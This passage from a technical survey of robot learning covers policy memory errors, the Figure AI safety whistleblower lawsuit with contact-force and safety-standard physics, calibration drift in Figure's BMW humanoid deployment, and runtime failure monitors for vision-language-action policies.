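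Written notes can also be false. Torne objects that a plain list of subtasks isn't physically accurate, since it records what the robot set out to do rather than what happened. MEM's notes are better in this respect, but they still depend on the model recognising whether a subtask succeeded. If the gripper drops a bowl behind the toaster and the notes record it as put away, the robot will probably go on to the next dish. A policy without memory might pick the bowl up if it came back into view.

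SEEK's counter has a similar weakness. If the policy predicts the end of a stage twice during one push of a button, the count is one too high from then on. The robot then stops one push early, and the button looks the same as it would after the right number of pushes.

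## Too much force: the Figure AI safety lawsuit

On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company, which makes the humanoid in the package-sorting video mentioned earlier. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). A CNBC report reprinted in Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) quotes his warning that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

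Figure denies this. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company fired Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. When these reports appeared, Figure had not yet filed its response and no court had tested the claims, so the account of the robots below comes only from Gruendel's side.

### What Gruendel alleges

Most of the physical claims concern Figure 02, the model that also worked at a BMW plant.

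- **Impact tests.** Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, quotes the complaint's description of a robot that moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. Gruendel estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull.
- **The refrigerator.** A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a stainless-steel refrigerator door, narrowly missed an employee and left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep.
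- **A near kick.** Mike Kalil's *Skull-Cracking Force* (2025), a blogger's reading of the complaint, adds that a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head.
- **Missing protection.** Employees allegedly stood close to the robots without barriers, training or a reliable emergency stop. Gruendel also claims that Figure gave up certifying its emergency stop, and that it removed another safety feature because the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, disliked how it looked.

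Gruendel had worked in robot safety for more than 20 years, including at Amazon, before he started at Figure in October 2024. He alleges that he found no formal safety procedures and no system for reporting incidents. He wrote a safety plan that Figure showed to investors, and he claims that Edelberg gutted it afterwards. His meetings with the chief executive, Brett Adcock, allegedly went from weekly to quarterly. Figure praised his work in a review in late July 2025, then dismissed him on 2 September, citing a change in business direction. The company later gave CNBC a different reason, which may help Gruendel's case but isn't evidence about the robots.

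The lawsuit may never settle how dangerous the robots are. According to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, Gruendel relies on two sections of California's labour code and on a common-law rule against dismissals that violate public policy. One section protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. The other presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of a complaint is retaliation, though the employer can rebut this. A jury could therefore find for Gruendel without deciding whether his measurements were right, or find for Figure because it had another reason to dismiss him.

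### From a wrong position to a force

The impact tests concern what the robot's body can do. How much of that strength a policy's mistake can release depends on the controller beneath it. Because the servo pushes harder the further the arm is from its target, the hand behaves roughly like a spring:

$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{actual}})$$

$K$ is the stiffness of the hand in newtons per metre. If the target lies 3 centimetres inside a tabletop, a hand with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m presses with 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3-kilogram bag. At 5,000 N/m, the same mistake produces 150 newtons of force.

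| Distance from hand to target | $K$ = 1,000 N/m | $K$ = 5,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 10 N | 50 N |
| 3 cm | 30 N | 150 N |
| 25 cm | 250 N | 1,250 N |

The last row shows what can happen between the policy's observations. A target position that moves at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in the half second between two observations. If something stops the hand at the start of that interval, the target keeps moving, and the force grows until the motors reach their limit or a protective stop cuts in.

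The stiffness at the hand also changes with the arm's posture. For a single joint with gain $K_p$ and a hand at distance $r$ from it,

$$K = \frac{K_p}{r^2}$$

If a joint has a gain of 500 newton-metres per radian, a hand half a metre from it has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, so a 3-centimetre error produces 60 newtons. If the arm folds until the hand is 25 centimetres from the joint, the same error produces 240 newtons, even though the policy outputs the same kind of target in both cases.

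The software could estimate the force because it has both the target and the actual position. But a policy like $\pi_0$ receives the actual joint angles but not the previous targets, so a hand resting on a table and a hand pressing hard on it can look the same to the network.

This is also why the gash in the refrigerator door doesn't show what went wrong. Figure's household robots run Helix, the company's own VLA, but none of the news reports identifies what was controlling this robot. A learned policy or a scripted movement could have placed a target behind the door. So could a person steering the robot remotely, as staff at 1X sometimes do with its home robot NEO. A broken joint sensor could also have caused the damage. If it misreads the angle by ten degrees, the servo tries to correct an error that doesn't exist, and with the gain above it pushes with about 175 newtons at half a metre.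 So there is no public evidence that a learned policy caused the incident.

### Why a blow differs from a push

The spring formula describes a hand that presses slowly. In a collision, the arm also brings its own motion, and this can matter much more. Suppose an arm with an effective moving mass $m$ hits a surface at speed $v$, and the surface gives way like a spring of stiffness $k$. All the energy of motion goes into compressing the spring:

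$$\tfrac12 m v^2 = \tfrac12 k x^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F_{\text{peak}} = kx = v\sqrt{mk}$$

The force is proportional to speed, but only to the square root of the mass and of the surface's stiffness. The table uses a moving mass of 4 kilograms and two illustrative surfaces, one about as soft as a chest and the other sixteen times stiffer.

| Speed of the hand | Soft surface (25,000 N/m) | Hard surface (400,000 N/m) |
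|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 160 N | 630 N |
| 1 m/s | 320 N | 1,260 N |
| 2 m/s | 630 N | 2,530 N |

These figures assume that the surface doesn't move. If a head is free to move and weighs about as much as the moving part of the arm, the peak force is 29% lower. This reduction doesn't apply when the head is against a wall.

The policy can't react in time to reduce the peak force. The force peaks about 20 milliseconds after contact on the soft surface and 5 milliseconds after contact on the hard one, while a single pass of the $\pi_0$ network takes 73 milliseconds. A joint controller that runs 1,000 times a second can react in time on the soft surface. If it starts braking 5 milliseconds after contact and the motors can pull back with 200 newtons, the peak force in an impact at half a metre per second drops from about 160 newtons to 100. The same braking would start too late to lower the peak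 on the hard surface.

Limiting the robot's speed before contact therefore matters most. This is a problem for a policy trained by behaviour cloning, which scores a fast movement past someone's face the same as one through empty air.

### How much contact is acceptable

Engineers already have limits for robots that work next to people. The usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists its four ways of sharing a workspace:

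- In **hand guiding**, a person moves the robot directly.
- With a **safety-related stop**, the robot stands still while a person is in its area.
- With **speed and separation monitoring**, the robot keeps its distance and slows down or stops as people approach.
- With **power and force limiting**, the robot may touch people, but neither its body nor its tool nor the object it holds may exceed set limits.

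The limits for contact between a robot and a person depend on the part of the body. Slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, describe a table of maximum values at the onset of pain for 29 body parts, with forces for blunt contacts and pressures for semi-sharp ones. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* traces the thresholds to tests on 100 people at the University of Mainz. Some of the other values come from the literature and have not been verified that way.

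The specification also separates clamping, such as trapping a hand against a table, from a brief bump, which people tolerate much better. For the chest, the industry guide *Cobot Safety* gives a limit of 140 newtons for clamping and about twice that for a bump. By the spring formula, a robot hand with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m reaches the clamping limit when its target is 2.8 centimetres inside the person. In the collision model above, the bump limit corresponds to a speed of 0.9 metres per second.

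According to the Fraunhofer slides, impacts to the head and neck are not allowed at all. A factory can meet this rule by mounting an arm at waist height and keeping heads out of its reach. But an adult-sized humanoid can reach the face of anyone sitting or kneeling nearby, and a home may also have children in it.

The chest values also allow a rough check of Gruendel's claim. Twenty times the pain threshold would be 2,800 newtons if he meant clamping and 5,600 if he meant a bump. In the collision model, a 4-kilogram arm produces those forces on a hard surface at 2.2 and 4.4 metres per second. A hand 0.7 metres from a shoulder turning at four radians per second moves at 2.8 metres per second. The claim is therefore physically plausible, at least for a blow against something hard. The news reports don't give the forces in newtons, the speed of the arm or the surface it hit, so nobody can use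 the test to predict what the robot would do to a skull.

At a conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, asked whether a force-limited robot is still acceptable if it is handling a knife. A push of 30 newtons exerts a pressure of 3 newtons per square centimetre through 10 square centimetres of palm, and 3,000 through one square millimetre of blade. An engineer who sets up a factory robot knows which tool it will hold and can assess that tool, but a household robot with a VLA might be asked to hold a sponge one minute and scissors the next.

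ISO's draft *Safety of machinery*, which applies to machinery in general, also limits the energy of a blow, and it covers contact with body regions up to the shoulders. For one group of impacts, the limit is 0.18 joules per square centimetre. Under that limit, a 4-kilogram arm can move at up to 0.95 metres per second if it touches 10 square centimetres of skin, but only 0.27 metres per second if it touches 0.8 square centimetres, the smallest area the draft considers. A corner or a fingertip therefore has to move far more slowly than a flat forearm.

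The basic requirements for industrial robots are in another standard, ISO 10218, whose 2025 revision incorporated the content of ISO/TS 15066. These rules were developed mainly for robots that don't have to balance. ISO has started work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that must balance.

Keeping a distance is hard in a home. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.5 metres per second while the robot's hand moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to notice and 0.3 to stop, the two come 1.1 metres closer before the hand stops. Many kitchens are too narrow to leave that much space, and a robot that hands someone a cup has to come closer anyway. Keeping a distance also requires sensors that reliably detect people. According to Kalil's summary of the complaint, Figure's robots lacked such sensors when the company turned towards homes. Adcock said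 in May 2026 that Figure would soon lease its newer model to households for about $600 a month.

### Stopping is no safe state on two legs

If a robot arm on a factory floor does something dangerous, a person can hit the emergency stop. The brakes lock the joints, the motors lose power, and the arm stays where it is. (It may still be pinning someone, but it won't push any harder.)

A humanoid on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without them, it tips over like a pencil standing on its point. For a simple model with the centre of mass at height $h$ and a small initial lean $\theta_0$, the lean after $t$ seconds is

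$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $h$ at 0.9 metres, a lean of 3 degrees grows to about 30 degrees in 0.9 seconds. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, more than 250 times the energy of the 4-kilogram arm at 1 metre per second. Pressing the button could therefore drop the whole machine on the person who needed protection from its hand.

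The robot can instead kneel or sit before switching off. That takes perhaps two seconds, during which the motors have to stay on, and it relies on the same sensors and software that may have caused the emergency. If a leg motor has failed or the robot is halfway up a step, it may not be able to kneel. Certifying an emergency stop is therefore much harder for a humanoid than for a fixed arm. This doesn't show why Figure gave up its certification, if it did.

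Losing a network connection raises the same problem. A humanoid that computes its balance on board can keep standing when the connection to a remote policy fails, but one that depends on the remote actions for balance falls soon after its current chunk of actions runs out.

### Gentler contact and its price

The simplest remedy is a softer controller, but a soft arm is less accurate. An unexpected load of 1 kilogram pulls the hand down by 1 centimetre at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and by 2 millimetres at 5,000 N/m. For a given load and position error, lowering the stiffness reduces the contact force and increases the sag by the same factor. Software can compensate for the sag, but only if the weight is known.

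Another option is to cap the force with a small program between the policy and the servo that stops the target from getting too far ahead of the hand. At a stiffness of 5,000 N/m, a maximum distance of 1 centimetre keeps a slow push below 50 newtons whatever the network outputs, but the hand then can't lift a 6-kilogram bag of laundry. The cap also changes the effect of commands the robot learned without it. If a demonstrator set the target 3 centimetres inside a heavy bottle to hold it, the capped gripper squeezes with a third of the demonstrated force, and the bottle may slip.

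Padding reduces the peak force most where the robot hits a hard part of the body. With a pad of 25,000 N/m over the hand, hitting the hard surface at 1 metre per second produces a peak of about 310 newtons instead of 1,260. On the soft surface, the peak falls only from 320 newtons to 220. The pad compresses by 1.2 centimetres at this speed and by 2.5 at twice the speed, so a thin pad would compress fully in a fast collision. Thick pads make it harder to reach into a cupboard or pick up a fork. Figure 03, which the company introduced a month before the lawsuit, has soft materials on its body.

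Figure also advertises fingertip sensors on that model that detect 3 grams. Touch sensing addresses a different kind of damage, in which the robot breaks what it holds. To hold an object of weight $W$ between two fingers with friction coefficient $\mu$, each finger has to press with at least

$$N = \frac{W}{2\mu}$$

A full paper cup that weighs 3 newtons needs a grip of 5 newtons per finger if the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.3. If the cup crumples at 8 newtons, the safe range of grip force is 3 newtons wide. For a gripper with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, that range corresponds to 3 millimetres of target position. At 5,000 N/m it is 0.6 millimetres, which is hard to hit for a network that judges distance from camera images. If condensation halves the friction, the cup needs 10 newtons per finger and crumples before the grip is firm enough. A touch sensor can still detect the first slip,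 and the robot could then put a hand under the cup. The policy has to learn this from demonstrations that include touch readings, and a person who steers the robot through a pair of small arms may not feel the slip.

The developers can also make safety part of the training objective. In constrained training, the policy practises by trial and error and seeks the highest success rate that keeps the expected cost of unsafe events below a limit $d$:

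$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[\text{success}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le d$$

The limit applies to the average over many rollouts. If it allows one hard collision in a thousand rollouts, a robot that does a hundred rollouts a day can have one every ten days without violating it. A tighter limit makes the policy more hesitant, and at the extreme, it never touches anything and never finishes a task. The policy also has to experience some collisions in training to learn to avoid them, so developers would do much of the training in simulation, where collisions do no damage. But contact between fingers, cloth and wet glass is among the hardest things to simulate accurately, so a real robot still needs the force cap and padding to reduce harm from collisions that training didn't prevent.

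## Wear and calibration drift: a humanoid in a car plant

In 2025, Figure 02 humanoids at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a welding fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. The task hardly changed from one car to the next, but the humanoids were slowly wearing.

### What the two companies published

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* is the main source on the deployment. BMW confirms part of this account. Torka's press release, *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, repeats the totals but gives no information on failures.

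| | Figure | BMW |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 months | 10 months |
| Running time | over 1,250 hours | about 1,250 hours |
| Parts loaded | over 90,000 | over 90,000 |
| Cars involved | over 30,000 | over 30,000 |
| Time per car | target of 84 seconds, no result | nothing |
| Cars with all three parts placed correctly | target above 99% per shift, no result | nothing |
| Interventions | target of zero per shift, no result | nothing |
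| Hardware failures | "minimal", most often in the forearm | nothing |

Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) pointed out that Figure had shared no data on how well its robots met the targets.

The total of 1,250 hours is 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of working days. That fits the reporting in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* (Del Rey, 2025). A BMW spokesperson told Del Rey that until some time in March 2025 the robot had only practised outside production hours, and that a single robot then did one task on the live line. In February, Figure's chief executive had written of a "fleet" performing "end-to-end operations".

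The running time also averages 150 seconds per car, compared with a target of 84. The robots may have worked more slowly than that or spent much of the time waiting for the line. Even if they met the 99% target, they could have misplaced parts on two cars in an average shift.

Figure doesn't say how much of the motion came from a learned policy, though BMW refers to motion sequences "trained in the laboratory". The geometry below applies to any controller that turns camera images into position targets, but it causes some extra difficulties for a learned policy.

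### The forearm

Figure reports that the forearm failed most often. It has to fit three joints into a narrow space and get rid of the heat from their motors. A small circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, over cables that moved with the wrist.

Figure hasn't published a diagnosis, but its redesign suggests the electronics were the problem. In the next model, Figure 03, each wrist motor's controller communicates directly with the main computer, which removes the board and the moving cables. If loading a part bent a cable only twice, 90,000 parts would mean 180,000 bends, and copper strands crack under repeated bending. Thermal expansion can't have mattered much, because a 30-centimetre aluminium forearm that warms by 40°C grows by only about 0.3 millimetres. But the same warming raises copper's electrical resistance by about 16%, so the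 motor produces more heat for the same torque, and the software eventually has to limit the current or stop the motor.

Drift, the slow change of a machine that still works, is harder to notice than a failed wrist. Figure mentions it only indirectly, saying that it built "field-calibration tools" so that different robots would perform alike. Calibration means measuring the fixed quantities that connect a robot's readings to the space around it, such as each joint's zero position and which way each camera points.

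### How a small shift misplaces a part

If the camera tilts or a joint's zero shifts after training, the network's output for a given image stays the same, but the hand arrives somewhere else. For an angular error $\theta$ and a distance $r$, the miss is

$$e = r\tan\theta$$

- **Camera.** A tilt of one degree misplaces a point 0.8 metres away by 14 millimetres.
- **Shoulder.** Half a degree of play in the shoulder moves a hand at a reach of 0.7 metres by 6 millimetres.

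The Spartanburg robots had to place each part within 5 millimetres, so either error alone would be too large unless corrected. At a distance of 0.8 metres, a camera tilt of 0.36 degrees causes an error of about 5 millimetres.

The servo can't correct a shifted zero. It turns the joint until the sensor reading equals the target, so its error signal is zero even though the joint is half a degree off. Play is worse because the error changes with the load. When gear teeth wear, the joint can move freely through a small angle, and an arm may rest at one end of that gap when it is empty and at the other when it holds a steel panel. If the angle sensor is on the motor's side of the gears, as it is in many robots, it doesn't register this movement.

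Worn fingertips weaken a robot's grip even when its joints are positioned accurately. If a part weighs 6 newtons and is held between two rubber pads with a friction coefficient of 0.6, each finger needs to press with 5 newtons. The policy has learned to set each finger's target 6 millimetres inside the part, which produces 6 newtons at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m. If the pads lose a millimetre of rubber and the friction coefficient falls to 0.4, the same command produces only 5 newtons when 7.5 are needed, and the part slips.

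Visual feedback can absorb some of this drift. If the head camera sees both the hand and the fixture, a camera tilt shifts both in the image but leaves the gap between them nearly the same, so a policy that keeps closing the gap will still reach the fixture. But a policy also receives joint readings, and on a well-calibrated machine it can learn to reach the right place from the fixture's position in the image and the joint angles, without relying much on where the hand appears. Behaviour cloning does not favour the first method if the second fits the recordings equally well.

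### Fourteen arms that wore differently

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a Google experiment in which between 6 and 14 robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins over two months. The arms' cameras sat in slightly different places, and by the end their grippers had worn to visibly different shapes. These differences made it hard for a network to rely on exact calibration.

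The network estimated the probability that a proposed movement would lead to a successful grasp, using the current image and an earlier image of the bin without the arm in the way. The robot sampled many movements, executed the best-rated one, took a new image and repeated the process. It scored its own attempts by checking whether the gripper had closed completely and by comparing pictures of the bin. The network learned from these attempts rather than by copying a person. Nobody calibrated the cameras precisely to the arms.

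Suppose each arm $j$ has its own unknown offset $b_j$, so that a command to move to $x$ takes the hand to $x + b_j$. With a single arm, the network can learn to correct for the offset and grasp well until the offset changes. With fourteen arms, no fixed correction works for all of them. A network that maps the object's position in the image to a hand position will make errors as large as the spread of the offsets. It can reduce these errors only by using information that is valid on every arm, such as the visible gap between gripper and object. The same applies to bent and worn fingers, since the training data include many versions of them.

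The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly. With continuous correction, the system failed about half as often as a version that chose its movement from a single look. In a later experiment on a second type of robot, combining data from different robots made grasping more reliable. But more robots also meant more data, and the researchers didn't collect 800,000 grasps with one unchanging arm for comparison. Grasping an object from a bin also requires less precision than a 5-millimetre placement.

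### What tests of camera and joint changes found

Recent policies start from far more varied data but can still be fragile. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested VLAs that did well on a set of simulated household tasks, changing one factor at a time, including the camera's position, the lighting, the background and the arm's starting pose. Changes to camera position and starting pose lowered success rates the most. Success could fall from 95% to below 30% under changes the researchers considered modest.

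These numbers show how much a high score can depend on the camera staying put. They can't be used to predict what a slightly sagging camera would do on a real robot, because the policies had trained on a narrow set of near-identical simulated scenes, and many of the test views probably differ by more than a degree. Changing the starting pose gives the policy unfamiliar but correct joint readings, so it doesn't test what happens when a joint's zero shifts and familiar-looking readings are wrong.

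Disturbed commands resemble the effect of a worn joint more closely. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied 17 kinds of disturbance to VLAs and found that actions were more fragile than images, instructions or surroundings. Making a policy robust to changes in its images did not make it robust to the other kinds of disturbance. The nearest evidence on joint play in real hardware comes from the low-cost SO-101 arm in the laundry section, where nearly every failure involved an unstable grasp or a repeated movement. Yu and Qiu didn't vary the amount of play, though, so how much it contributed to those failures is unknown.

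### Why the success rate is a late warning

A policy can lose accuracy for a long time before its success rate changes much. Suppose a new robot's placements scatter around the correct spot with a standard deviation of 1.7 millimetres, and any part within 5 millimetres counts as correct. Wear then shifts the average placement to one side, one millimetre at a time.

| Average shift | One part placed correctly | All three parts placed correctly |
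|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 99.7% | 99% |
| 1 mm | 99.0% | 97% |
| 2 mm | 96% | 89% |
| 3 mm | 88% | 68% |
| 4 mm | 72% | 38% |

The first millimetre of drift lowers the success rate for the whole car by two percentage points, the third by 21 and the fourth by 30. At 240 cars a shift, the first millimetre raises the number of faulty loads from two or three to about seven. A supervisor might notice the increase, or put it down to a bad batch of panels or a bent rack. Workers can also hide the drift by nudging the rack to where the robot now reaches.

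The surroundings drift too. Lamps dim, dust settles on lenses, and a fixture that takes thousands of panels wears at its locating pins. When the success rate drops, several things have usually changed since the policy was last known to work. Drift also spoils comparisons between policies tested weeks apart, since the later one runs on an older machine.

Measuring the drift directly reveals it much faster than tracking the success rate. If the robot touches a fixed point on the fixture at the start of each shift, a millimetre of drift shows up within days, before it has ruined many parts. The success rate is still necessary, because a single touch can miss play that appears only under load and doesn't measure the condition of the fingertips.

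### Recalibrating, varying the data or learning on

Recalibration tries to return the machine to the state that the policy expects. The robot moves its hand through a few dozen poses while a camera records where the hand appears. Software then looks for the joint offsets $b$ and the camera position $c$ that best explain what the camera saw:

$$\min_{b,\,c}\; \sum_i \left\lVert\, p_i - g(q_i + b,\; c) \,\right\rVert^2$$

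Here $q_i$ are the joint readings in pose $i$, $p_i$ is the hand's measured position in the image, and $g$ is the position predicted by the robot's geometry. The procedure needs no new demonstrations and can take minutes. It estimates only the quantities in the formula, so it can't restore friction to a worn pad, and a single offset can't describe play in a joint.

If a policy's demonstrations came from an arm whose shoulder was miscalibrated by half a degree, the policy has learned to work with that error and may do worse on a perfectly calibrated arm. Engineers therefore have to calibrate the robots that collect the data as carefully as those that run the policy.

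Varied training data makes the policy less dependent on exact calibration. Developers can use several robots, as Google did, or randomize camera angles and friction in simulation. But the policy loses precision. If it has to work with cameras tilted by up to two degrees either way, it can't use the image to locate an object 0.8 metres away to better than about 28 millimetres, unless other cues reveal the tilt. A policy with memory can find such cues in its recent observations. For its 2019 robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI trained a network with memory in simulations whose physics kept changing, so that it could infer from the last few seconds how the hand was responding. The real hand kept working with a rubber glove on, or with two fingers tied together.

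Continued learning updates the policy with data from the robot in its current condition. In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian and colleagues (2020) took a trained grasping policy and moved the gripper ten centimetres to one side, which roughly halved its success rate. Training on about 800 more grasp attempts, less than 0.2% of the original data, restored it. Continued learning also covers changes nobody thought to measure, such as worn pads. But someone has to test every update, and after a few months each robot in a fleet may run a different policy. An adapting policy can also hide a fault by learning to compensate for a loosening joint until it fails.

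For a plant like Spartanburg, where the task is fixed and the tolerance is tight, frequent recalibration seems the best first choice, with varied training data to handle the drift that remains. A home robot has no calibration fixture to touch every morning and nobody to interpret the result, so it has to rely more on the other two approaches.

### Figure 03 at the same plant

Figure 03 came to Spartanburg in 2026 to do a different job, as Weber (2026) reported in June in *Humanoids Take on New Role at BMW's U.S. Assembly Plant*. The robot takes unsorted parts out of large containers and places them in the right order on a trolley for the assembly line. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes this as the model's first demonstration in a logistics workflow at the plant. A reporter from Automotive Manufacturing Solutions watched it work on site for the article *Retooling on the move at BMW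 Spartanburg*.

The companies have released no success rates or intervention counts for the task. In *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, BMW told Automotive Logistics that it was still validating the task, and gave no target for the number of robots. The containers don't arrive in exactly the same position, so the robot has to correct its movements by sight. Figure 03 runs for four to five hours on a charge, and a second robot can then take over. The policy therefore has to work on two bodies with different wear, so calibration between robots is part of the daily routine.

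The new hands should help because they have cameras in the palms, close to the objects they grasp. A one-degree camera tilt misplaces a point by 14 millimetres at 0.8 metres, but by less than 2 millimetres at 10 centimetres.

There is little public evidence on how the redesigned forearm holds up. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*, Figure's chief executive reported that a Figure 03 on cable power walked 560 kilometres on a treadmill in nine days. It took 1.2 million steps, about as many as Figure 02 took during the whole BMW deployment. Walking that far is a demanding test of the legs but puts little strain on the wrists. In May 2026, a group of Figure 03 robots sorted 249,560 packages over about 200 hours, taking turns to charge. Sorting did exercise the wrists, but the total doesn't show whether any needed repair. Yeniçağ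 also reports that Figure stopped using Figure 02 at the end of September and sent most of the remaining robots to a foundry in Finland for recycling because their custom parts were hard to take apart.

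## Noticing failure while it happens: monitors for vision-language-action models

When a worn fingertip lets a part slip, the policy keeps sending the commands for carrying it, so something else has to detect the slip. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) describe a runtime monitor that looks for two signs of trouble inside a VLA and needs no examples of failure. They tested it on six real tasks and in simulation, with $\pi_{0.5}$ and a smaller VLA called X-VLA.

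### Why a policy raises no error

Ordinary software often stops when something goes wrong. A program that tries to open a missing file gets an error, and a conventional motion planner can return a failure when no safe path exists. A neural network policy has no such output. It turns any input of the right size into a chunk of actions, so $\pi_0$ would produce 50 joint targets even from pictures of a dark room.

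The code around the network doesn't detect these failures either. When a mug slips out of the gripper, the camera still delivers an image, the network still returns numbers in the right format, and the servos still reach their targets, so no program throws an exception. An engineer can add a check for one particular failure, such as an alarm when the gripper closes completely, but that alarm would also go off when the gripper holds a thin cloth.

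Behaviour cloning doesn't teach a policy to decline a request, because the demonstrations contain only movements. The policies in Spa-Bench had no way to decline, and they acted even on impossible requests.

### From Sentinel to SAFE

Sentinel, which Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines two checks. The first compares successive action chunks where they overlap, since a failing policy tends to change its planned actions for the same moment. Sentinel samples many chunks each time and compares their distributions, because a policy may have several good options. The second check uses a vision-language model to assess from video of the rollout whether the task is progressing, which can catch a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing.

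Both checks are slow. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured 67 milliseconds for one run of $\pi_{0.5}$ alone and 224 milliseconds with Sentinel's consistency check. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, report that their small detector ran more than 2,000 times as fast as a monitor based on a vision-language model.

FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't need failure data, which is slow to collect on a real robot and can involve breaking things. It learns what observations look like in successful rollouts and raises an alarm when a new observation is too different from them. It can raise false alarms, because an unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily a failure.

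Gu, Ju and colleagues used both failures and successes in *SAFE* (2025). They looked at a VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before they become actions. When the policy failed at different simulated tasks, the features ended up in the same region. SAFE is a small network that turns them into a failure score.

The usual measure for such scores is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, SAFE reached 81% on the tasks it was trained on and 78% on other tasks, while the best detector from FAIL-Detect reached 80% and 71%.

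SAFE has a weakness in its training labels, which mark every moment of a failed rollout as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the detector learns to treat the good grasp as a failure too.

### The two signals in VLA-FAIL

**Feature distance** measures how unusual the policy's internal features are compared with those on its fine-tuning data. For each position $k$ in the action chunk, the software computes in advance the average feature vector $\mu_k$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. During a rollout, the score is

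$$s_{\text{feature}} = \max_k\; (f_k-\mu_k)^\top\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (f_k-\mu_k)$$

where $f_k$ is the current feature vector. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the normal variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an independent one has a standard deviation of 2, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the score in the first feature and 0.06 in the second.

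A policy like $\pi_{0.5}$ starts from random noise, so its features would differ from run to run even with identical images. VLA-FAIL therefore computes the features from the same noise every time.

**Chunk disagreement** is a cheaper version of Sentinel's consistency check, which compares only the single chunk the robot was following with the next one. If each chunk has $H$ actions and the robot executes $R$ of them, the last $H-R$ actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first $H-R$ of the new one:

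$$\hat s_t = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{v_d}\cdot\frac{1}{H-R}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\left|a^{\,t-1}_{R+i,d}-a^{\,t}_{i,d}\right|$$

The index $d$ runs over the three coordinates of the hand's position. The divisor $v_d$ is the range of positions that the new plan covers in that direction, with a minimum so that a nearly motionless hand doesn't produce huge scores. A disagreement of 1 centimetre counts as 0.05 if the hand is about to travel 20 centimetres, and as 0.5 if it is about to travel 2. The monitor then smooths the result, since a policy can change its plan once for a good reason:

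$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat s_t$$

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score passes its own threshold.

Chunk disagreement works best when the robot makes fast, jerky movements in an unfamiliar situation. Feature distance tends to do better when the robot keeps retrying the same action or falls back on a default movement that doesn't fit the scene. In a retry loop, each plan is consistent with the previous one (reach, close, lift, go back), so the chunks agree even though the robot makes no progress.

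Both signals can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores its instruction. The white cup example from Spa-Bench is probably such a case. Detecting that mistake requires a judgement about the task itself, which the next section covers.

Chunk disagreement should also depend on how the robot runs its policy. Real-time chunking pulls each new chunk towards the old one, which would hide some of a confused policy's disagreement. If a person moved the target plate, the chunks would disagree even though the policy was reacting correctly. Seligmann and colleagues didn't test either situation.

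### What VLA-FAIL detected

The table shows how well each score separated failed from successful rollouts of $\pi_{0.5}$, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Each task had roughly 80 rollouts. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a monitor that guesses at random scores about the share of rollouts that failed. That share varies between rows, so scores in different rows aren't directly comparable.

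| Task | Chunk disagreement | Feature distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The table's results for $\pi_{0.5}$ support this only weakly, since chunk disagreement alone was clearly better on three tasks and the combination was slightly better on the other three. The combination looks more useful for X-VLA, where it scored 0.91 or higher on five of the six tasks and usually gave earlier warnings than chunk disagreement.

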